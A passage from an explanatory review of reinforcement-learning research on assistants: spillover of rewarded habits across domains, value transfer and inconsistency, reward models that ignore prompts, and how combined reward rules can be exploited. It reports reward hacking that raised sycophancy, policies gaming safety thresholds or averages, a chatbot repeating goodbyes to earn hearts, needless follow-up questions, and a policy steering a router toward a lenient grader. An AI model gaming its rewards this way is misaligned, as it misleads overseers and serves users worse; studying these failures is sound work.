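A small mathematical model in *Connect the Dots* (2026), a study of training agents to adapt to their surroundings, shows how this can happen. A policy chooses between two actions in two contexts. Each context is a pair of numbers (z₁, z₂), which is (0.6, 0.4) in the first and (0.4, 0.6) in the second. The first action is right in the first context and the second action is right in the second. The log-odds of choosing the first action are

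w₁z₁ − w₂z₂ + (b₁ − b₂)

where the weights w and the biases b are what the policy learns. Only the weights interact with the context. The biases favour one action or the other everywhere.

Suppose training rewards the first action in the first context. The update changes each parameter in proportion to its influence on the choice. For an update of size s, the log-odds of the first action rise by 2.52s in the first context and by 2.48s in the second, where that action is wrong. The two increases are nearly equal because the contexts look similar and the biases are the same in both.

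When both contexts are equally common, training in the second pushes the bias terms back, so the policy has to learn to tell the contexts apart through its weights. When one action is right much more often, the policy can raise its average reward by favouring that action regardless of context.

OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Adding the same amount to a word's log-odds in every context multiplies its odds by the same factor, and a rare word's odds are almost equal to its probability. If ChatGPT learned a general tendency to use creature words, their frequency would therefore rise by about the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, which is roughly what OpenAI observed. The match doesn't prove that ChatGPT learned this way, since a large network can distinguish contexts in far more ways than a policy with four parameters. But it suggests that spillover depends partly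 on whether any reward in other contexts discourages the behaviour.

### Beam's needless questions

A faulty reward caused the creature words, but Beam's needless follow-up questions came from a reward that was working properly. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model talked with a simulated user in 59% of its tool-use tasks, for about 13 turns on average. In some tasks it had to ask questions because the user didn't give all the necessary information at the start, and the habit spread to other conversations.

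Reflection kept the original reward, because a customer-service agent that lacks an order number should ask for it, and changed the reward in the domain where the questions were unwelcome. There it added two graders to the helpfulness reward. One penalised unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions and self-validation. The other penalised withholding content, such as by asking for clarification instead of answering, or refusing without good reason. Reflection gave more weight to flags that matched human labels more precisely. It then multiplied the helpfulness reward by the resulting factors, so an answer worth 0.8 would earn 0.4 if its combined factor were 0.5.

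Reflection reports that the penalties reduced both the follow-up questions and the requests for clarification, but gives no figures. To repair the problem this way, a developer who rewards a behaviour in one domain may have to penalise it in several others, and decide separately for each penalty when the behaviour is appropriate. For the person with the biopsy letter, the best answer might include a brief question about how much they want to know, which a crude penalty on questions would discourage.

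Reflection also developed a way to predict, before a run, which behaviours a reward will amplify. Let π be the share of the model's answers that show a behaviour, and L the log-odds of that share. Let g be the behaviour's advantage, meaning how many standard deviations higher those answers score than the alternatives in the same group. Under GRPO, the behaviour changes at a rate of approximately

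dL/dt ≈ 2κηg π(1 − π)

where κη is a learning constant that the team fitted on a single run. The reward amplifies behaviours with a positive g and suppresses those with a negative one. Rare behaviours change slowly at first. The factor π(1 − π) is about 0.01 when 1% of answers show the behaviour and 0.25 when half do, so the log-odds move about 25 times faster in the second case.

A related equation predicted how much each reward would rise across 318 training runs, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler forecast, based only on the best answers the model could already produce, had a correlation of 0.46. Reflection used such predictions to design filters and reward changes to reduce formulaic structure and unnecessary formatting.

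These forecasts can be wrong when a behaviour spreads from another domain. If the conversational reward neither favours nor penalises goblins, g is zero in conversation, and the equation predicts that goblins will stay as common there as they were. Measuring g separately in each domain would miss the spillover.

### From conversation to mathematics and code

Training in one domain can improve skills in another through the same process. Yin and colleagues found that a general reward model worked better for conversation in their mixed runs of mathematics and chat. They designed their wider study to separate the prompts a model trains on from what scores its answers, since the two usually change together.

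Every main run used the same optimisation algorithm and made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many academic fields, or open-ended chat, and either a verifier or the general reward model scored the answers. The table compares verifier training on mathematics with reward-model training on chat for three starting models.

| Starting model and training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
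|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, before training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, before training | 68.4% | 32.9% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 82.4% | 87.2% | 35.6% |
| Chat with a reward model | 81.0% | 90.2% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters, before training | 43.6% | 54.9% | 20.8% |
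| Mathematics with a verifier | 46.8% | 56.7% | 23.3% |
| Chat with a reward model | 47.2% | 56.7% | 35.1% |

Chat training improved mathematics and coding about as much as verifier training did, even though nothing checked whether the answers were correct. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. On the smaller Qwen model, training on mathematics with a verifier raised the conversation score by 25.6 points, less than half the 56.9 points from chat training. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower conversation scores but also ranked chat training higher, at 21.9% compared with 8.9% for verifier training.

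Both the prompts and the grader affected conversation scores. With competition problems as prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the smaller Qwen model's score only from 29.9% to 34.3%, perhaps because solutions to such problems differ mainly in whether they are right. With the academic questions, which leave more room for explanations to vary in quality, the same change raised the score from 35.1% to 47.8%.

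Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after chat training, so the mathematics gains did not come only from neater formatting. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The coding result is less surprising, because 24% of the chat prompts were about technology and computing. But verifier training on mathematics helped coding just as much, with almost no programming prompts.

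Some of this gain may not be transfer of newly learned skill. The Qwen models were base models, trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. After training on 1,000 chat prompts, the smaller one scored 83.5% on coding, about the same as after 5,000. Such a fast gain suggests that training mostly brought out abilities the model already had, which several kinds of reward might do equally well. The Llama model had already learned to follow instructions, and its coding score rose by only 1.8 points under either kind of training, although its conversation score rose by 14.3 points after chat training. A developer adding a new grader to a nearly finished assistant would probably see results closer to Llama's than to Qwen's.

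Further evidence suggests that training in other domains can't replace practice on unfamiliar kinds of problem. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model reached about 97% on a logic test only when trained on logic problems. With training on other domains, its scores mostly levelled off at roughly 30%. The study suggests that pretraining had included few such problems, so other training would have had little existing ability to bring out.

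Later training can also erase earlier gains. After chat training, Yin and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen model a second stage in which a verifier supplied the reward. When this stage used competition mathematics, the model's conversation score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%. When it used academic questions, the score fell only to 60.4%. The loss therefore depended on which domain came next.

### Whether values spread too

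OpenAI's 2026 research on beneficial behaviour comes closer to testing trade-offs between values than the examples of a verbal tic and skill at mathematics, which involve none. OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved results on several other alignment tests, but it did not release the details of its training data. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Beneficial Trait RL* and published their data. Training OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps with GRPO improved the trained traits in domains outside the training set and made the model more robust to prompts that pushed it towards a bad persona.

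The effect was much weaker on the other models they tried. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. The result suggests that good conduct can spread between domains, but doesn't show that it reliably does. Bad conduct can spread as well. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding rewards raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training didn't reward sycophancy.

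### Forecasting which values move together

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on many others. They drew 66 values from Claude's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding a preachy tone. They had enough preference data to train on 49 of them, with 4,000 pairs of answers for each. In a second version of the experiment, they instead trained the models to imitate 5,000 examples of each value. They ran the experiment on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

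The tests were 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Suppose a is a model's average score for acting on some value before training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ is its score afterwards. The transfer to that value is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap to 1, so G is 0.5. If the value instead falls from 0.6 to 0.3, it halves, so G is −0.5.

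Training a model on one value also moved its other values a good deal. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on preference pairs, the trained value had an average G of 0.33, while the other values moved by 0.18 on average, ignoring direction, and the largest fall was −0.79. Rewarding one value can therefore substantially weaken another. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them sycophantic and substantially raised their error rates, which is a concern for a companion grader that rewards comfort.

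The wording of two values barely predicted how much training on one carried over to the other. The correlation between transfer and the similarity of their descriptions, as measured by a standard language tool, was only 0.05. Training on one principle can leave another unaffected, even when the two appear next to each other in a developer's document in much the same language.

Comparing values by the model's internal activity worked better. For each value, the team had the model write answers that supported it and answers that opposed it. The average difference in internal activity between the two sets gives a direction for the value, known as a persona vector. The more closely two values' directions agreed, the more training on one tended to raise the other. The best methods based on internal activity reached a correlation of 0.45 between similarity and transfer. The highest possible figure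 was about 0.89, because two values have a single similarity score, but training on the first may raise the second more than training on the second raises the first.

A correlation of 0.45 explains only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings, so results from another model may be a better guide. The full tables of transfer effects had correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 among models trained by the same method, even across model families and sizes. The correlations fell to between 0.58 and 0.69 between preference-trained models and models trained by imitation. The tested models shared their training data, which probably made their results more alike. A developer might still learn more by training a small model on each planned value, using the same method as for the real assistant, and measuring what else changes.

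These forecasts concern spread between values, not between domains. The results can suggest that rewarding comfort will reduce candour. But because the training examples for each value covered many topics, they can't show whether rewarding comfort only in companion chat will soften answers to questions about cancer treatment. Also, neither training method was reinforcement learning against a grader.

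The persona vectors also helped predict how well a model keeps to a combination of values. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values and scored each set's coherence, the average similarity between its vectors. They then inserted an answer that violated the trained values into a conversation, had the user ask for more, and checked whether the model returned to those values. Models trained on more coherent sets recovered more often, with a correlation of 0.43. Coherence measured from the written descriptions had no significant relationship with recovery.

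A developer with several graders could use this method to look for clashes before training by comparing the vectors for the values each grader rewards. But choosing values by coherence alone would be risky. Six values that all amount to politeness would score well, and an assistant sometimes needs both candour and comfort because they favour different responses.

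## Whether assistants hold the same values across contexts

An assistant with consistent values should make the same choice when only the setting changes. In the largest test of this, researchers gave five models the same choices as part of a news article, a school essay and other tasks. They were responding to earlier claims that language models have stable values that can be measured with simple questions.

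### One scale for every outcome

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and the models could answer only "A" or "B". The team repeated each question with the options in both orders to estimate the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

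They then fitted a formula based on the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's work. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the model chooses x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability, much like the sigmoid in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the utilities differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model chooses the higher-utility outcome about 76% of the time. The formula fits badly if a model tends to choose x over y, y over z and z over x, because no single scale can produce that cycle.

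The formula fitted larger models better, and for the largest the chance of such a cycle was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. They also calculated exchange rates by fitting the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to each kind of outcome, where N is the quantity. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The logarithm makes such rates sensitive to small changes in utility. If *a* is the same for both countries, a rate of ten to one requires a utility gap of *a* × ln 10, or about 2.3*a*. Halving the gap would reduce the rate to about three to one.

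### The same choices in five settings

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated a smaller version of the experiment and varied the task. In one line before the question, the researchers told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script (the text of a personal video). In another line after the options, they told it to reason within that task before choosing. A neutral version contained only the question. They avoided telling the model to play a character, since that would be expected to change its answers.

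The researchers used 50 outcomes concerning human life, money, animals, world events, the power of AI systems and the model's own survival, which make 1,225 pairs. In each setting, each model judged every pair ten times in each order, for a total of 122,500 judgments per model. The researchers fitted separate utilities for each setting and set "no change from the current state" to zero in all of them as a common reference point.

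In a companion experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has cooler people and which has a higher life expectancy. Together, the two experiments produced over 1.2 million choices.

The broad order of outcomes was similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings, and nuclear war and mass extinction stayed near the bottom in every setting. But with 50 outcomes, a correlation of 0.96 allows a typical (root-mean-square) shift of about four places. On average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two settings.

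| Model | Outcomes that changed rank between at least two settings | Median shift in rates of exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 44% | 1.69 times |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 60% | 2.15 times |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 70% | 2.33 times |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 times |
| Average | 60.8% | 2.47 times |

The team measured the shift in exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's in each of the five settings, ignoring the sign, and then dividing the largest ratio by the smallest. For example, if the largest ratio came from a news article, where averting a death had twice the utility of receiving a million dollars, and the smallest came from a Reddit post, where it had 0.8 times the utility, the shift would be a factor of 2.5, close to the average in the table. For comparisons of human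 life with large sums of money, the median shift was a factor of 1.89.

These figures probably overstate the instability. The gap between the largest and smallest of five estimates includes random error as well as real change, and a ratio can vary widely when the utility in its denominator is close to zero. The average shift across all pairs of settings is 1.55 times instead of 2.47. The ratios also compare utilities, not numbers of lives, so we can't use them directly to revise the ten-to-one figure for GPT-4o.

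The researchers checked whether the settings mattered more than wording or chance, but only on Llama 3.3 and only for the country comparisons, not the rates of exchange. Changing the setting produced significant differences in 22 of 60 tests (37%), compared with 3 of 30 (10%) for paraphrasing. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, produced significant differences in 8 of 150 tests (5%), about what chance alone would produce.

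Letting the models reason before choosing also affected the results. When Qwen3 had to choose immediately, its median shift in rates of exchange fell from a factor of 2.33 to 1.36. But in the country experiment on Llama 3.3, removing the reasoning raised the number of significant differences from 22 to 41 of 60. The setting affects choices even without written reasoning, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

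Choices about animals and human life changed most. Rankings differed significantly in 34% of comparisons between settings for animal outcomes and 24% for human-life outcomes, but only 7% for world events. Some human-life outcomes differ only in the region where someone is saved. If a model gives these outcomes nearly equal utilities, a change in their ranking may reflect only a slight change in how much the model values each life.

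The Reddit setting had the largest effect. It led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rank owing money, and even a housing crash, higher. The neutral question was the next most unusual setting, so the answers to it can't be treated as typical preferences that the other settings distort.

### How much of the stable-values claim survives

These results are compatible with much of what Mazeika and colleagues found. They showed that a model's choices in one setting fit a single scale, but a model could have one coherent scale when it writes news and another when it writes a vlog.

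Their claim that the scale is robust also holds for the changes they tested. They translated the questions into seven languages, rephrased them, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software-engineering logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated throughout, and the low rate for paraphrasing in the later study is consistent with this. But the logs were unrelated to the choice, whereas Trhlik and colleagues made the choice part of the task, as it often is when people use an assistant.

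Trhlik and colleagues' results mainly undermine the idea that a rate of exchange measured with a bare question applies wherever people use the model. The results don't show whose preference the model was expressing. A vlog script is written in the user's voice, and a Reddit post has a particular audience, so the model may have predicted what such a writer would say. The team acknowledges that it didn't separate this possibility from a change in the model's own preferences.

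An assistant that drafts a provocative post for a user can reasonably express views in it that it wouldn't give as advice. A developer would have more reason to worry if the same user then got different advice about a medical decision because they had been drafting the post.

### Shifts that can be justified

Some details should change a moral judgment. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) give the example of a person who wouldn't smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but might for their own child. The law and the illness are the same in both cases, but a parent has a special duty to a child. An assistant that judges the parent more leniently could be applying the same values to a different situation.

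One shift in Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings is much harder to justify. The outcomes in the Multitudes experiment included preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself, and averting one preventable death, with a separate outcome for each of seven world regions. In the school-essay setting, Claude ranked restraining the AI above averting the death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog setting and for none in the other three settings. The outcomes were the same in all five settings, and a school assignment is no reason to value a life less.

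Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which saving or helping someone might require breaking a moral rule, such as "Do not kill". They also wrote versions that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family or friends. Each model answered every version 60 times, with different question formats and the options in both orders.

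Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, and most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points. A model that broke a rule in 20% of its answers to the original dilemma would break it in 25% to 35% after a typical shift. Models that followed the rules strictly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others, so a good result on a fixed set of dilemmas is weak evidence of steady judgment.

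The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, and people's answers shifted too. Replacing a stranger with someone close had the largest effect, at 12.2 points, followed by vivid suffering at 10.5 and explicit benefits at 8.3. For most models, explicit benefits had the largest effect. Even models that often agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily change their answers in the same cases as people did.

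A response to a detail isn't right just because people have it. A description of terrified screams may help a reader grasp how serious the harm is, but it doesn't change how many people will be saved. A developer has to decide which details should matter before it can count a shift in a model's answers as an error. Sauter and Schirmer raised and lowered a model's sensitivity by adjusting its internal activity while it answered. They suggest that a legal assistant might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more.

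### Short answers and long ones

The length of an answer may affect the values an assistant expresses, even though a request for more detail isn't a reason for different priorities. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared short and long answers from five families of models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. For the short answers, the models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food.

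Each action came with a list of the values it supported, drawn from a set of 301. The researchers used TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games, to infer how strongly a model held each value. They treated each choice between two actions as a match between two teams of values, and a value's rating rose when the model chose the action it was listed under.

For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those that reflected their most important values. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and the researchers scored each value by how early it first appeared, so values that usually appeared earlier ranked higher.

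The priorities inferred from short and long answers were only weakly correlated. Further training to make the models useful assistants modestly improved the match. Priorities inferred from answers with 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other than either were to those from answers with five. Priorities were less consistent on public issues, such as crime and automation, than on everyday dilemmas.

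This is weaker evidence of inconsistent values than it first appears. Choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks, and a good writer might open with the argument that needs the least explanation. The estimates are also noisy. The order of values varied when the researchers repeatedly generated long answers of the same requested length to the same prompts. Larger models may do better. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer who checks an assistant's values with multiple-choice questions should also check the longer answers that users read.

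### Reward models that overlook the question

An assistant can also be inconsistent because its reward model doesn't respond when a request changes in a way that matters. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, built a test from pairs of prompts that look alike but need different answers. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the three primary colours in additive colour models (red, green and blue), and the second asks for those in subtractive models (cyan, magenta and yellow).

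Given a prompt and two answers, reward models with 7 billion parameters chose the right answer only 53.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 83% for people. The same models scored 75.6% on ordinary test data. A likely reason is that ordinary preference data compares two answers to the same question, so a reward model can do well by recognising good writing without checking closely what the user asked.

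A second version of the test kept the answer fixed and had the reward models pick the prompt it belonged to. They scored 49.4%, which is less surprising because standard training doesn't teach them to compare scores between prompts.

Shen and colleagues compared separate reward models for four tasks with a single model trained on all four. The shared model chose the right answer 53.0% of the time, almost the same as the separate ones. Both were close to guessing, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer either design.

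To see whether the problem affected the assistant, the team trained two policies on Stack Exchange questions. One used a standard reward model, and the other used a reward model also trained on pairs of similar-looking prompts. On 500 test questions, human raters gave the second policy an average usefulness score of 57.8% and the first 50.9%. Relevance and factual accuracy were nearly the same for both. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the second policy scored 3.89 and the first 3.44 on single questions. On longer conversations, they scored 3.18 and 2.39.

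Later work has reproduced parts of the finding about reward models. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that, on reasoning tasks, reward models mostly judge whether a solution is internally coherent rather than whether it fits the question. According to the conference abstract, removing the problem statement barely affected their scores, while changing the numbers affected them a lot. In Zhou and Li's 2026 test of style, the best reward models did much better than the 2023 models but still made many mistakes.

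Newer reward models seem to take some account of the prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) rescored answers under the wrong prompts and found that the penalty varied between models. It also found that raw scores carry useful information across prompts. When six reward models each selected the top 30% of answers to many different prompts, the selected answers averaged 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4 for helpfulness, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

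These later studies test reward models but don't repeat the comparison of trained policies, so the evidence that a more consistent reward model produces a better assistant still comes largely from one 2023 experiment with a pair of small models. That experiment measured usefulness, so it doesn't show whether the assistant's values became more consistent.

### What pretraining may explain

The studies of choices, moral dilemmas and answer length all measured finished assistants. None varied the number of preference models, so they can't show whether using a single one would have made the assistants more consistent.

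Comparing Llama with Qwen3 doesn't clearly show whether one reward model or many graders keeps values more consistent. Meta described using one reward model for Llama 3, while Qwen3's developers described using many graders. Qwen3 changed more than either Llama model in the utility experiment, but in the country experiment Llama 3.3 showed significant differences in 22 of 60 tests and Qwen3 in 21. The models also differ in size, design and training data, and any of these could matter more than the graders.

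Pretraining may explain much of the variation. A model learns from news reports, school essays and Reddit posts whose writers have different priorities, so a prompt that resembles one of these sources may bring out the priorities common in it. Trhlik and colleagues favour this explanation because they found the effect in models of different designs from three countries. Sauter and Schirmer found that sensitivity to moral details was related to the number of parameters and the amount of pretraining text. Neither study tested the explanation by changing the pretraining data.

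Pretraining also affects the reward models that grade an assistant's answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama with ones built on Gemma, Google's family of open models. The researchers had each reward model score every word or part of a word in its vocabulary as a possible answer to a prompt, and looked at which scored highest and lowest. They traced differences in the reward models' values to the pretrained models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

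A developer who builds a medical grader on Llama and a companion grader on Gemma could give them different values even if the same people labelled the data for both. Using one base model for every grader would remove that source of disagreement, but all the graders would share the base model's biases, as would a single preference model built on it.

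## How combined scores and routing can be gamed

When several graders score a policy's answers, the developer needs a rule that turns their scores into a reward. Training can exploit a weak rule even if every grader is accurate. The weakness depends on whether the rule switches between scores, adds them or puts a limit on one of them.

### A threshold between safety and helpfulness

Before Meta moved to a single reward model for Llama 3, it trained Llama 2 with two. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, suggested that the conflict between helpfulness and safety might confuse a single model. Each of their reward models gave an answer a score between 0 and 1. If S is the safety score and H the helpfulness score, the reward was

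S, if the prompt had a safety tag or S was below 0.15

H, otherwise

Meta tagged the prompts in its dataset that might lead to unsafe answers. On all other prompts, the safety score mattered only when it fell below 0.15.

Suppose the policy's answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.90. The table shows how the reward depends on the safety score. The last column gives the reward after applying the logit function, ln(p / (1 − p)), as Meta did before standardising the rewards.

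| Safety score | Reward | Reward on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| 0.14 | 0.14 | −1.82 |
| 0.16 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.20 |

Raising the safety score from 0.14 to 0.16, which takes it past the threshold, adds about 4 units to the combined score, while raising helpfulness from 0.90 to 0.95 adds only 0.75. Raising the safety score above the threshold adds nothing more, so a policy could learn to write answers that are only just safe enough.

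Many unsafe answers would score above the threshold even without such learning. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored that low. The other 45% would have received their full helpfulness score on an untagged prompt. Many prompts in that test set were adversarial and would probably have been tagged, so the share of unsafe answers missed in training may have been quite different.

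The rule can also give a bad answer a higher score for being less safe. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 and a safety score of 0.16 gets a combined score of 0.05. If its safety score drops to 0.14, its combined score rises to 0.14. This probably matters little, because the policy can raise its score far more by becoming helpful.

Touvron and colleagues did not report any of these exploits. They compared their reward models with a more general one trained on varied public data, to check that the scores were not drifting away from human preferences. They saw no divergence and thought that repeatedly updating the models might have helped. However, comparing overall scores could easily miss answers whose safety scores bunch just above 0.15. A graph of safety scores on untagged prompts would be a better test.

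### Adding scores that vary by different amounts

A weighted sum has no threshold, but the weights can be misleading because a grader's influence also depends on how much its scores vary between answers.

Suppose a developer adds a caution score and a usefulness score with equal weights. Among the answers to one prompt, the caution scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the usefulness scores 0.5. If the two are uncorrelated, the variance of the combined score is 0.05² + 0.5² = 0.2525. Caution contributes 0.0025 of that, or about 1%, although it has half the total weight.

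GRPO's rescaling removes differences of scale between graders when each prompt has only one grader. If the developer adds several graders' scores first, GRPO rescales only the total, so the differences remain. The next table compares this with standardising each grader's scores separately, adding them, and then standardising the total.

| Answer | Caution | Usefulness | Policy receives, scores added first | Policy receives, each grader standardised first |
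|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 1 | +1.09 | +1.41 |
| B | 0.45 | 1 | +0.90 | 0 |
| C | 0.55 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 |
| D | 0.45 | 0 | −1.09 | −1.41 |

When the developer adds the scores first, answer B scores nearly as high as answer A, even though B is one of the least cautious answers in the group. If the usefulness grader has a flaw, a policy can exploit it with almost no penalty from the caution grader.

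Standardising each grader's scores separately gives the two graders equal influence but makes it harder to keep values consistent. In this group, 0.05 points of caution equal one standard deviation. If the caution scores for another prompt had a standard deviation of 0.2, the same 0.05 points would equal only a quarter of one. The weight of each point of caution relative to usefulness would then depend on which other answers the policy wrote, rather than on what the user needs.

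Adding the raw scores keeps the rate fixed, though perhaps at a level nobody intended. To fix it at an intended level, a developer could measure the typical spread of each grader's scores once, across many prompts, and always divide that grader's scores by that constant.

### A limit on average harm

A developer can also set a limit on harm and let the algorithm find the weight that enforces it. *SAFE RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, with a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The adjustable weight in the PKU-SafeRLHF experiments comes from this method.

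A limit needs a zero point, which ordinary preference scores lack, so the researchers used extra labels to set one. Annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The cost model treats this label as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. An unsafe answer should then have a positive cost and a safe answer a negative one.

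Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. But it is hard to guarantee this for every answer a policy might write, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d, which makes the limit stricter or looser. To enforce the limit, training adjusts the policy to minimise the following quantity and adjusts λ, which can't be negative, to increase it:

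−average helpfulness + λ (average cost + d)

λ rises while the policy is over the limit, which increases the penalty on harm, and falls once the policy is within it, which gives helpfulness more weight. The developer doesn't have to guess the right weight in advance or keep it fixed throughout training.

A limit on the average harm score lets very safe answers offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example of two answers with harm scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". A policy can lower its average by making an already safe answer more cautious, which can leave some answers needlessly restrictive and others harmful.

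One experiment started with a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. More training under the average limit did not make it safer. The experiment didn't compare domains, but the same averaging would let very safe small talk offset dangerous medical advice.

Their remedy replaces each cost with max(cost, 0), so a very safe answer no longer offsets an unsafe one. The two answers in the example now count as 0 and 5, so their average is 2.5, which is over the limit. Peng and colleagues found that this improved safety in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The number of unsafe answers fell even when the starting model already met the average limit.

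As with Llama 2's rule, an answer gains nothing by being safer than the boundary requires. But here the penalty shrinks gradually to zero, so a small improvement in safety doesn't cause a large jump in reward. The remedy still depends on the cost model putting the boundary in the right place, because a harmful answer that it scores just below zero receives no penalty.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta later tested a combination of three reward models on real users of its chatbot. One scored helpfulness, one scored safety, and the third predicted whether a user would react to an answer with a heart (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*).

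They combined the three with a variant of the "mixture of judges" from Meta's *The Perfect Blend* (2024). This framework gives each goal its own reward function and optimises the policy under constraints, partly to reduce reward hacking. In the variant, each reward model had its own prompts, and a weight determined how much its task counted in training. For each prompt, the policy generated four answers and learned from the highest-scoring one. A penalty limited its drift from the starting model.

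The team kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied only the weight for hearts. It then randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight for hearts | Heart reactions compared with baseline | Helpfulness score compared with baseline | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
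| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to about one message in a thousand, so a 28% increase raises the rate from 0.100% to 0.128%. The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The policy learned this association. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye again and again. In another example, the reply to a user's greeting was that it had been nice to chat. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

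The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly on it, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. Hearts also rose when Meta trained the chatbot on it, but an answer can earn a heart without being very useful.

Giving each reward model its own prompts probably made the problem worse. The helpfulness model didn't score answers to the prompts used for hearts, so it couldn't penalise a premature goodbye there. Han and colleagues suggest optimising for hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. They expect the helpfulness model to accept a goodbye when the user is leaving, but not one repeated every turn.

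Refusals caused a similar problem. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model for hearts sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. The team tried filtering the training data, but this helped little, so they relied on the safety model to correct the bias. The safety model was also scoring different prompts, and safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts.

### Who can change the grader

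A policy in training controls its answers but usually not its prompts. If a router chooses the grader from the prompt alone, as with Llama 2's safety tags, a policy that writes single answers can't influence the choice. The policy can influence it when the choice depends on the answer, as with the threshold of 0.15. BayesianRouter also reads both answers before it picks a reward model, so a policy might learn to write in a style that leads the router to pick a lenient one. In long conversations, a policy can influence even a router that reads only prompts, because its answers affect what the user writes next.

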